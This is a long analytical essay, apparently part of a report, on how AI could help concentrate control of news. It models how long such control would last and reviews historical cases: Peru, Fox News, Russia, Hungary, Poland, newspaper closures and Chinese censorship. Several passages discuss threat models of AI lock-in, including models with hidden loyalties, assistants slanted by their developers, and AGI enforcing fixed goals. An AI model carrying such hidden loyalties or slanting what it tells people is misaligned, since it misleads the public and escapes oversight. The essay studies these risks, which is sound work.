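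Old news matters too, because anyone who wants to reexamine a past event needs the record. To erase a printed article, a censor has to find every copy. If most people read old news through one company's archive, that company could change an article for everybody at once, or leave it intact but hide it from searches. Saved copies are a cheap defence. Publishers could also release a digital fingerprint of each article on the day it appears, which would reveal any later change. But somebody outside the company has to keep the copies, and the public has to trust whoever presents them.

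Future models will learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. Among the things that could make it harder to know what is true, Hadshar lists chains of AI-written content that cite one another. How badly this would damage the record of a single fact depends on how much human reporting continues. Suppose that half of all human-written accounts of the road contract name the minister's friend, and that each generation of models mentions the name only 90% as often as the text it learned from. If people write a fraction h of each generation's training text, the share of accounts that name the friend settles at

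50% × h / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − h))

When people write 20% of the text, the share of accounts that contain the name settles at 36%, and when they write 5%, it settles at 17%. If they write none, the name slowly disappears, and only 6% of accounts contain it after 20 generations. The numbers are invented, but in this model any steady supply of human reporting keeps the name from disappearing. It would disappear only if a developer filtered the human reports out of the training data or reporters stopped writing about the case.

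### How long control would last

The simplest way to put a number on permanence is to give control a fixed chance, p, of ending each year. The probability that it survives t years is then

(1 − p)^t

If p, the yearly chance that control ends, is 5%, control has a 36% chance of surviving 20 years and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. The 5% is only an example and is not based on data. Control would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if p were about 0.07%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the minimum that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count as very stable, p would have to be below one in a million.

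To reach such figures, AI would have to weaken every check on control. Suppose the 5% comes in roughly equal parts from insiders, outside reporting, the deaths of rulers, rival powers and popular resistance. If AI removed four of these and left the fifth as it was, p would still be about 1%. Control would then have an even chance of surviving 69 years and almost no chance of surviving 1,000.

The yearly risk could also keep falling, which is what MacAskill's escape velocity amounts to. If p starts at 5% and halves every ten years, control has about a 36% chance of never ending, because the later risks shrink so quickly that they add up to little. If p halves only every 30 years, that chance is about 5%. Whether control is permanent therefore depends as much on how fast rulers improve their tools as on how secure they are at the start.

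Not knowing p also makes long-lasting control more likely than the average value of p would suggest. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI leaves p at 5% and a 10% chance that AI cuts it to 0.01%. The average is about 4.5%, and if p had that value, control would have practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. But under this person's estimates the chance is 9%, nearly all of it from the second case. A person can therefore think permanent control is unlikely and still have good reason to guard against it.

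Better censorship alone would not raise the risk close to 0.07%. Some person or system would have to maintain control through deaths, quarrels, wars and new inventions, so accounts of indefinite lock-in rely on AI that does not exist yet. The enforced constitution requires an AGI whose goals stay fixed for centuries. Loyal police and soldiers would have to be machines that can replace humans, and self-enforcing treaties require a reliable way to determine a model's goals. A hidden loyalty would have to survive many generations of models without weakening or being noticed.

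Much less advanced AI could weaken insiders and outside reporters. Companies can already supply newsrooms with models, adjust what an assistant tells people and search employees' messages for a leaker. Hadshar made a similar distinction in the interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, extreme concentration of power would not be much of a concern, but moderate concentration, within the range of historical precedent, still would be.

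AI could also give control new ways to fail, which weakens the assumption that nothing will replace the old checks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a public dependent on fact-checking AI is vulnerable if the system fails or someone hacks it. Hadshar, replying to a reader of *New 80k problem profile*, suggests that relying on copies of the same AI raises the risk that they all fail together. A government that replaced its officials with copies of one model would gain loyalty, but a single hidden flaw could bring down the whole administration. More advanced AI might find and repair such flaws. Still, a yearly risk of 0.07% allows for only one fatal failure in about 1,400 years on average.

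### Objections to permanence

A country could let a few AI companies dominate its news and later reverse that. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step towards an irreversible outcome does not automatically support the rest. People who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the option of replacing it and institutions that can change the arrangement. By the same reasoning, evidence that two AI assistants answer most of a country's political questions would not be enough to show that courts, competitors and voters could do nothing about it.

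People who believe in an early point of no return can reply that such proof would arrive too late to be useful. That is a fair argument for taking precautions, but it cannot replace evidence, because people could say the same about almost any disaster they feared. Better evidence would be serious errors that journalists exposed but nobody corrected, or newsrooms that tried to change AI supplier and could not.

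AI may also spread too widely for anyone to lock anything in. Hadshar accepts in the profile that progress could come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power used to run a model, which could give more people equally good AI. An intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace, might never start, or might slow down and let those who are behind catch up. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere forever. Hanson thinks only a sudden leap in AI capability might make this possible, and doubts that such a leap will happen.

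One reply is that a small lead can grow into an enormous one. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that both grow as e^(t²), one of them one unit of time ahead. The leader is larger by a factor of e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, even though the follower never slows down. This result depends on accelerating growth, since the ratio would not change if both economies grew at the same constant rate.

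MacAskill also thinks that a single country could lock in its own institutions without ruling the world, as long as it could keep its position among other powers. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against permanent control of the world's news than against permanent control of one country's. But that country would still have to keep out foreign AI models as well as foreign newspapers for as long as the control lasted.

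Most people who are powerful today would lose out if one small group won, so they have their own reasons to resist. Hadshar treats this as one of the main grounds for optimism. Ministers, generals, billionaires and newspaper owners all have something to protect and some means of protecting it. People who want power may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

But people with a shared interest may not act on it. In Besley and Prat's model, every owner will stay silent for a large enough payment, and an owner offered protection by the winning side may prefer that to a fight. Hadshar also warns that if everyone suspects everyone else of trying to take over, some may try to seize power first. Powerful people also have to know what is going on to resist, and epistemic interference would make that harder for them too.

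The last objection is that control of the news may be a result of political power, not a cause of it. A government that commands the courts and the police can usually control the press, and may lose that control when it loses the courts and the police. If so, the chance that control of the news ends in a given year is roughly the chance that the regime ends, and better newspapers or AI assistants would do little to change it.

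Hadshar expects each kind of power to make the other easier to get, and cites an argument that coups are coordination games, which plotters win by keeping everyone else from acting together. This helps explain how 60 troops could depose the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers could carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces that small could not have beaten a united army, so much depended on what the other soldiers believed was happening. Information can therefore help decide who takes power in a coup, which may be over in hours. It is much harder to say how much a government that lasts for decades owes its survival to the news, because it also has police, money and jobs to hand out.

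## Historical studies of what controlled or missing news does to politics

How much a government will pay to control the news is one measure of how much it depends on that control. Governments rarely leave records of these payments, but Peru's intelligence chief did in the 1990s. Elsewhere, researchers have relied on accidents, such as a television signal that reached one town but not the next, or a newspaper that closed on a date set decades earlier.

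### What silence cost in Peru

Alberto Fujimori governed Peru from 1990 to 2000. For most of that time the country had elections, an opposition in Congress, courts and private media, but the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly bribed people in all of these institutions. He demanded signed receipts and filmed many of the payments, partly to keep track of more than 1,600 people and partly so he could ruin anyone who changed sides. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out how much Montesinos paid each kind of person. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

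| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | less than $300,000 |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | more than $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess because many of their receipts are missing. The television total leaves out favours such as help with lawsuits, and the state also directed its advertising to friendly outlets.

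The money bought detailed control. Channel 2's contract let Montesinos review each day's news programmes before they aired, and the channel could not mention a candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. Montesinos said he met the owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

Montesinos could bribe politicians cheaply because he needed only some of them. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He didn't need the other 52. He also needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But any widely watched channel could do serious damage on its own, so every owner could hold out for a high price,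 as the bargaining model of media capture predicts.

McMillan and Zoido add that people will protest only if they expect others to join them. People who learn of a crime from a television broadcast also know that everyone else has heard about it. Montesinos probably paid channel owners larger bribes than judges partly because the owners were richer. But the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe. The bribes also show only what Montesinos thought television was worth, and he could have been wrong.

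Montesinos could use force instead of bribes, but this drew protests and foreign condemnation. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over the channel's news. In 1997 the channel revealed that Montesinos's income was far above his government salary. The Interior Ministry then took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, which the law required of channel owners, and a compliant judge handed the channel to minority shareholders. People demonstrated in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it held a hearing on the case.

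Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He was also unconcerned about its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, because it printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached 2 million people. But his bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape that showed him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change parties. The tape reached two opposition politicians, including Luis Iberico, a journalist whom Channel 9 had agreed to fire for $50,000.

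The other, Fernando Olivera, played the tape at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began to show it too. Fujimori, who had won re-election in May, fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

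In the bargaining model, a single published report is enough to defeat the government. Peru was more complicated, because independent newspapers had printed accusations of corruption for years and Montesinos had denied them. The tape was much harder to deny, and it came out when the economy was weak and many people were already angry about a rigged election.

In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma telling officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, but transcripts spread online and thousands protested. Kuchma waited for the protests to end and stayed in power. One outlet outside a government's control can therefore help to bring that government down, but only if enough people see the report, believe it and are ready to act.

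### What slanted news does to votes

Fox News started in October 1996 and had to persuade each local cable company to carry it, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of the towns it served, and Adelphia in 7.5%. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns, some with Fox and some without.

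The towns with Fox were more than twice as large on average as those without it, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for such differences. After these adjustments, the two groups had similar voting records before Fox arrived. DellaVigna and Kaplan also found that having Fox in 2000 did not predict changes in the vote from 1988 to 1996, before the channel began broadcasting. This makes it less likely that Fox went to towns that were already becoming more conservative.

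Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it, or about 200,000 votes nationwide. The effect was small compared with the 3.5-point overall swing in those towns, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The share of individual viewers Fox persuaded is much less clear. Fox persuaded 3 to 8% of the viewers who were not already Republicans if the audience is everyone who remembered watching in the past week, but 11 to 28% if it is only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing. The second range is higher because the same number of votes comes from an audience about a fifth of the size. An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so even the estimate for whole towns is sensitive to the data and methods.

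The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. It did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, which suggests that viewers had not learned to discount the slant.

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas that could receive the signal with areas that could not but were similar on measured characteristics. Access to the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

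The fall in the government party's vote was more than ten times the effect of Fox, probably because Fox was one more channel among many, while the Russian channel was the only national television the government did not control. Russian voters had also had less time to form party loyalties. In areas without the channel, the government party's vote was about nine points higher than it would have been with it. The government's allies later took over the channel. The study shows that the government did not run the channel, not that the channel was impartial.

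An owner can also change the news without measurably affecting votes. The Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local* discusses work by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain on the Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned nearly 200 American television stations. In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 more. Ten of them had their own news programmes, and Martin and McCrain compared these ten stations with others in the same cities before and after the sale. Anything that affected a whole city, such as a hurricane or an election, should have changed the news on both groups.

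After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of their airtime for national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of the usual amount, and the share for local politics fell by about 1.5 points. The stations' language also moved to the right, by about as much as one typical station differs from another. But Sinclair increased its coverage of scandals around Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. National stories are cheaper because one studio can make them for every station, so saving money probably explains part of the change.

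Martin and McCrain had only about three months of data after the sale and did not measure votes. Daniel Moskowitz found that local television news teaches people about their governors and senators and encourages them to split their votes between parties. So less local news could make people vote more along party lines, even if the news has no political slant.

### Audiences that choose what they agree with

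Sceptics argue that slanted news mostly attracts people who already agree with it. In 2000, 37.5% of Fox viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of people who did not watch it. This 11-point gap is weak evidence that Fox changed its viewers' politics. CNN and CNBC had a similar pattern, which suggests that Republicans were more likely to watch news channels of any kind.

The Fox and Russian studies largely avoid this problem because they compare places rather than viewers, and whether a town gets a television signal doesn't depend on whether one of its residents wants to watch. In Russia, people who watched the independent channel were more likely to vote for the opposition even after the researchers accounted for how they had planned to vote a month earlier, so choice of channel cannot explain the whole effect.

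Sceptics can still argue that viewers' ability to choose limits an owner's influence. If viewers leave when the news becomes slanted, the owner is left persuading people who already agree. The Sinclair evidence partly supports this. The newly bought stations lost about 600 of a typical 25,000 households per programme, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. But stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households per programme than their local rivals. Viewers may therefore leave slowly, although those stations may have been less popular to begin with.

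The sceptics are right about the average voter in a country with many channels, but their case is weaker where people have no alternative source of news, as in the parts of Russia without independent television.

### What happens when local newspapers disappear

News can also go missing without anyone trying to suppress it. About 50 million Americans have limited access to local news, according to Medill's *News deserts hit new high* (2025). It is hard to show that newspaper closures cause political problems, because a town in decline may lose its newspaper and its good government at the same time.

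Matherly and Greenwood (2023), in *No News is Bad News*, studied corruption prosecutions across all 94 federal court districts from 1996 to 2018. They looked at the closure of 65 major daily newspapers and left out smaller ones, which rarely have the resources to investigate. After a closure, a district had 7.3% more corruption cases per person, 6.8% more charges and 6.0% more defendants, relative to the trend in other districts. Districts averaged about 43 cases a year, so the increase is roughly three cases a year per district. George Mason University (2024) reports slightly higher figures from the published version, including 7.4% for cases.

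Matherly and Greenwood tentatively suggest that corruption prosecutions rise after a newspaper closes because corrupt officials, who see the paper as their main danger, take more risks once it is gone. In their account, the FBI, which uncovers far more cases than reporters do, carries on as before. Prosecutors are unlikely to have become more zealous after a closure, since they told the researchers that corruption is always a high priority. But the pattern depends on prosecutors staying independent. If a government controlled both them and the press, corruption could rise while the number of charges fell.

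Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, looked at what local governments pay to borrow money. After a newspaper closed, the interest rate on new municipal bonds rose by about 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. For bonds that depend on the income from a particular project, where money is easier to misuse, the rise was 10.6 basis points. An average issue is $65 million and lasts about ten years, so ten extra basis points cost

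$65 million × 0.001 × 10 = $650,000

At the average increase of 5.5 basis points, the cost is closer to $360,000. The campaign group Rebuild Local News scales such figures up to the whole country in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, but that total is an extrapolation, much less reliable than the figures for individual bonds.

To separate the effect of a newspaper's closure from that of the local economy, Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbouring county of similar population that still had one. Rates rose by 7.3 basis points more where the newspaper had closed. After a closure, rates rose by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but did not change significantly in counties where many remained. If a weak economy were the cause, rates should have risen in both.

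Finally, they used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took business from newspapers. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and closures traced to it raised rates by four to six basis points. Craigslist also weakened the newspapers that survived, so some of this increase may come from thinner reporting rather than closures. Either way, the harm comes from losing journalism, not from a declining local economy.

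Lenders had reason to be wary, because after a newspaper closed, local governments had about four more employees per 1,000 residents and larger deficits. States with high internet use fared no better than others, which suggests that online news had not replaced the lost newspapers.

Newspaper closures can also make elections less competitive. The *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, on a date its owners had set 30 years earlier, so the timing did not depend on that year's politics or economy. *Do Newspapers Matter* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2009) compared suburbs where many people had read the *Post* with suburbs where few had. In the suburbs that had relied on it most, fewer people ran for local office in the year after it closed, incumbents won more often, and turnout and campaign spending fell. The design is convincing, but the study covers only one newspaper, so the size of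 the effects is uncertain.

This can also happen when a newspaper stays open. Nieman Lab describes a study of 11 California newspapers in which cities whose papers had cut staff most sharply had less competition in mayoral races. A change of owner may be enough. Ewing (2025) studied newspapers owned by private equity firms and other investment companies and found more coverage of national politics and sport, at the expense of people's knowledge of local elections and their turnout in them.

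There is also some evidence that newspaper closures make voters more partisan. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018) compared communities that lost a newspaper with similar ones that did not, and found that fewer people voted for different parties for president and Senate where a newspaper had closed. They used 110 closures between 2009 and 2012, mostly of weeklies, as they explain in *When newspapers close, voters become more partisan* (The Conversation). They think people relied more on party labels once the newspaper had gone, rather than simply knowing less about politics. The communities may still have differed in ways the researchers could not match.

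### Small effects on votes, larger ones on accountability

The average effects on votes and turnout in the United States are modest, large enough to decide only close elections. Fox moved less than one vote in a hundred, and one more daily newspaper raised turnout in national elections by about 0.3 percentage points, according to Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*.

The effects on accountability look larger. Hayes, in *The Local News Crisis and Political Scandal*, followed newspaper coverage of scandals involving state politicians and members of Congress from 1990 to 2022. A scandal now gets about a quarter of the coverage it once did, largely because newspapers have fewer reporters. Politicians whose scandals got less coverage were less likely to leave office or lose votes. Some of that link may exist because minor scandals get less coverage and also deserve less punishment. Even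 if that explains much of the link, coverage has fallen enough to matter.

The two kinds of effect are hard to compare because a 7% rise in corruption cases is a proportional change, while Fox's half a point is a share of all votes. A small shift in votes usually leaves the same person in office, but weaker scrutiny affects how that person behaves every day. Unpunished corruption could therefore be a better warning sign than an election swing if someone used AI to suppress a particular kind of news.

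### What carries over to AI

The newspaper closures are probably the closest parallel, because the damage doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Craigslist wasn't trying to weaken the press, but it took away much of the income that paid for reporters. AI assistants could also reduce newspapers' income by keeping readers off their sites. AI may be a better substitute for local journalism than the early internet was, since it can read every contract a council publishes, but it cannot summarise an audit that officials have hidden and no reporter has obtained.

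The effect of slanted AI would depend on what other news sources people use. A slanted assistant that is one source among many resembles Fox News in 2000, and might shift a fraction of a percent of votes. If every popular assistant left out the same news and most people had no other source, Russia in 1999 would be the better comparison. Neither comparison is very close. People watched television for hours, while an assistant may give a two-paragraph answer to one question. But people often choose a news channel for its politics and an assistant for its help with work or homework, so they may be less likely to leave an assistant because of a political slant they never looked for.

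The effect of an AI assistant would also be harder to measure. The Fox and Russian studies needed towns that could not receive the channel for comparison. A developer can release an assistant to a whole country in one day, which leaves no obvious comparison group, so researchers would need experiments or the company's own records.

Peru is a useful guide to what a government might want from the media, but AI could remove some of the weaknesses that brought Montesinos down. He needed so many accomplices that he kept tapes and receipts, and someone he trusted took one of the tapes. A government that dealt with only a few AI companies would need fewer accomplices and fewer records. The tape was also damaging because viewers believed it. Kouri had to claim the $15,000 was a loan, and few people believed him. Today a politician in his position could say AI had made the video, and people would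 have to decide whether to trust whoever had checked it.

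## Historical cases of media control that ended or lasted

Fujimori lost control of Peruvian television within months of a tape leaking, but other governments have controlled the news for decades. To undo that control, the people who hold it have to lose power, and then someone has to repair the news. The first step took eight years in Poland, sixteen in Hungary and forty in East Germany, and it has not happened in Russia. The second usually starts quickly, but some of the damage remains afterward.

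### Poland: a reversal in six days

The nationalist party Law and Justice came to power in Poland in late 2015. In January 2016 it let the treasury minister choose the heads of public television and radio, and later that year it gave that power to a new council where its own people had a majority. More than 200 journalists resigned or lost their jobs. For almost eight years the public television company, TVP, praised the government and attacked its opponents.

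Poland's government never controlled TVN, a large private broadcaster with an American owner. In 2021 parliament passed a law that would have forced the owner to sell, but President Andrzej Duda vetoed it after the United States objected. Poles who distrusted TVP could therefore still watch another national channel.

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December. The members of the media council still had years left to serve, and Duda, an ally of the old government, could veto any law that removed them. The state owned all of TVP's shares, so the culture minister bypassed both the council and Duda and used ordinary company law to dismiss TVP's board on 19 December. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, and a new evening news programme started on 21 December.

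The legal dispute lasted much longer. Duda vetoed money for public media, and the minister responded by putting TVP into liquidation, which let a government appointee keep running it. The Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen, ruled against the liquidation, and the government ignored the ruling. But the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which was critical of the old TVP, also doubted that the takeover was legal. TVP was still formally in liquidation in 2025. Several of its former presenters and many of its viewers had moved to TV Republika, a private conservative channel.

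Control of TVP changed in six days, which is impressive but also shows how little protection the broadcaster had from whoever was in government. A future minister could use the same method to take it back.

### Hungary: control that did not save the government

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and had several ways to control the news. It filled the media regulator with its own nominees, put public broadcasting and the state news agency, MTI, under one organisation, MTVA, and directed state advertising to friendly outlets. Businessmen close to the government bought private outlets. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

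Fidesz eventually lost power despite its control of the news. In February 2024 the independent news site 444 revealed that Hungary's president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child sexual abuse. Péter Magyar, until then a little-known Fidesz insider, denounced the government in an interview on a YouTube channel, and more than a million people watched. InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026) reports that Magyar's party, Tisza, won enough seats in April 2026 to change the constitution. Control of the news may have helped Fidesz win its three previous elections, but critics could still reach the public through independent sites and YouTube, which contributed to its defeat.

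Journalists at MTI demanded editorial independence immediately after the election, according to Јаковљевић (2026) in *Мађарску чека највећа медијска реформа у савременој историји*. The new government acted more slowly. Magyar had promised to suspend the public broadcaster's news after the vote, but this did not happen, according to Lengyel (2026) in *Benyújtotta a közmédia átalakítását célzó törvénycsomagot a Tisza, itt vannak a részletek*. Instead, in June, Tisza introduced a bill to abolish MTVA and separate MTI from the broadcasters. A new supervisory body would have equal numbers of government and opposition members, along with independent journalists.

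Hungary's parliament passed the law on 23 June, and the old managers' terms ended on 27 June, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). A government minister was in charge until new managers arrived. Teraz.sk's *Novým šéfom verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku je Attila Kert* (2026) reports that the board chose Attila Kert, the head of Euronews' Hungarian service, by six votes to one on 21 November. Kert has promised to restore the broadcaster's credibility and investigate Russian influence there, according to Euronews (2026).

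Tisza had the votes to change the law and Tusk's coalition did not, so the Hungarian reform has a firmer legal basis than the Polish one. But it was not done carefully. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarn startet Expertenforum zur Reform der öffentlich-rechtlichen Medien* (2026) reports that in late July, a month after parliament passed the reform, the ministry began consulting experts on how to carry it out. Portfolio.hu's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) warned that the bill left in place loopholes that had caused trouble before. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, approved of the balanced boards and open competition for jobs, but thought that a few political appointees could still undermine the newsrooms. It is too early to know whether these concerns are justified, since the new head has only just been chosen and there has been no election under the new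 system.

The law also leaves much of the old system in place, because it deals with public media and most of the captured outlets were private. It cannot bring back *Népszabadság*, once the country's leading left-wing daily, whose owner stopped publication overnight in October 2016. Its reporters found other work or left journalism, and its readers have had ten years to get used to alternatives.

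### Russia: 25 years and the same ruler

NTV, the independent channel that reduced the Russian government's vote in 1999, belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky. Police arrested him in June 2000, a month after Vladimir Putin became president. Gusinsky agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in return for the authorities dropping the charges. He then disowned the agreement, but Gazprom was a shareholder and creditor of NTV, and it took over the channel in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights later condemned the use of detention to pressure him into selling.

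Many of NTV's journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6. After a minority shareholder sued, a court ordered TV-6's parent company to be liquidated, and the channel went off the air in January 2002. Some of the same people started again at TVS, which the authorities shut down in June 2003. The staff could have rebuilt an independent newsroom several times, but the government kept closing the channels where they could do it.

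The internet later gave Russians other sources of news, but the state has restricted those too. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, parliament set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and regulators blocked Facebook and many news sites. TV Rain, an independent online channel, moved abroad. That March, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. The channel cut away within seconds, and the next day's news went out as usual. A dissenting insider can expose hidden control of a news outlet, but Russian viewers already knew that the state ran Channel One.

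State control of Russian television has lasted 25 years, which is at the lower end of what counts as entrenched for a generation. Russians born when Gazprom took over NTV have never seen a national television channel that could freely criticise the president. But one man has dominated the country throughout, so we cannot tell from this case whether the control would survive him. A government can, as Russia's has, keep control for a generation without AI, using lawsuits, friendly owners and prison sentences.

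### East Germany: the party lost its papers, but the monopolies stayed

The ruling party of East Germany controlled the press from the state's foundation in 1949. It owned the largest newspapers, regularly told editors what to print, ran the only news agency and supervised the training of journalists. It could not keep out West German television, so most East Germans had access to outside news for decades while the regime stayed in power.

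West German broadcasts became more dangerous to East Germany's ruling party when other things had already weakened it. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, crowds demonstrated in Leipzig, and the Soviet Union declined to send in troops. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned on 18 October. On the evening of 9 November, West German television reported that the gates in the Berlin Wall were open slightly before they were, and the crowds that gathered after the report helped to get them opened.

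The party's control of journalism collapsed almost as fast. Within weeks, East German television was showing the comfortable estate where party leaders had lived. On 5 February 1990, less than four months after Honecker's resignation, parliament guaranteed freedom of the media.

The structure of the newspaper market changed much less. Before reunification, each district had one dominant party newspaper. Afterwards, the agency that privatised East German companies sold these papers, mostly to large West German publishers, and most of the new local papers founded in 1990 soon failed. Many regions still had one dominant newspaper, though a party no longer controlled it. A country can therefore end political control of its news while its news market remains largely concentrated.

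### When uncensored news is free and few people read it

East Germans wanted to watch West German television. Censorship may be easier to maintain where people have stopped looking for what they are missing, and Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around the government's blocks on foreign websites. They assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

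| Group | Students |
| --- | --- |
| Free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months | 313 |
| Free access, plus encouragement to read foreign news for the first four months | 650 |
| Encouragement without access | 328 |
| Neither | 185 |

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that described blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from the domestic press's. Two months of quizzes followed. In each of four rounds, students could earn $2.50 by answering a question using information that was easy to find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which was blocked in China.

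Access alone had very little effect. Chen and Yang found that only 55% of the students who received the access tool without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so the low uptake was not because students ignored free offers. Active users of the access tool spent their time on Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

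Encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but during the quizzes the students who had activated the tool averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Much of this reading continued after the quizzes stopped. When students who never activated the tool are counted as zero, the encouraged group read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than the group with access alone. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The tool was worth $25 a month, or $450 over the whole experiment, but it had almost no effect on news reading until the researchers added at most $10 in prizes.

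When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, and 52% either renewed it or planned to buy a similar tool. Politics cannot explain all of this demand, because about 21% of the students who had received access alone also meant to keep it, and they had read almost no foreign news. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors* reports that the encouraged students' trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower than that of students without exposure. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest.

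In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look". The experiment suggests that this is not enough, since the newsletters already did it. The students seem to have valued the site only after reading it for a while. But everyone received the newsletters before the quizzes, so the experiment can't show whether the quizzes would have worked on their own.

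The news did not spread far beyond the people who read it. If a student who browsed foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Using these results in a simple model of the student population, Chen and Yang calculated that giving many more students access would not inform the rest, but giving every student both access and encouragement would. Low demand therefore protects the censors, but they would lose that protection if someone raised demand.

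The participants were elite students, who may be more curious than most people but also have more to gain from the existing system. About a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The experiment also did not test lifting censorship for a whole country, where friends, teachers and television would all start discussing the same news. Still, it is good evidence that people may not seek out news when it becomes available again, so a new government can open the archives and free the broadcasters in a month and find that most people keep reading what they already read.

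### Newspapers that nobody has to suppress

No government closed the local newspapers that the United States has lost, so none has to fall before they can return. Even so, the losses are accelerating. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, and 75 start-ups in the last year. After adjusting for the difference in periods, that is roughly two closures for every start-up. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238, the largest annual rise in at least five years.

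About 5,400 newspapers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. If closures stopped tomorrow and every start-up replaced a lost newspaper, replacing the 3,600 that have gone would take

3,600 ÷ 75 = 48 years

Even that is too hopeful. Start-ups also fail, and the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) found that almost all of them are in metropolitan areas. Many of the places without news are rural. But counting outlets may exaggerate the loss of reporting, because one good website can cover a county that once had three weak weeklies.

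Newspaper jobs are harder to replace than newspapers. Poynter (2025) reports that American newspapers have lost more than 270,000 jobs in two decades. The *Southern Illinoisan* now has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, and a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois has almost no local journalism. In October 2026, a non-profit started covering the region with help from a $100,000 grant, which might pay for one or two experienced reporters for a year.

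### What is slow to rebuild

A new owner can hire reporters quickly if enough of them are still looking for work, as at NTV in 2001, when a whole newsroom was ready to move. Hiring is harder after ten years, when the experienced people have retired or changed careers and nobody has trained their successors.

Sources take longer to develop because they depend on personal trust. A civil servant with an incriminating audit is more likely to call a reporter who has attended council meetings for five years than a stranger from a new website. A former reporter told the Medill Local News Initiative that no journalist now routinely visits far-flung Illinois counties. Officials and residents there may never have met one.

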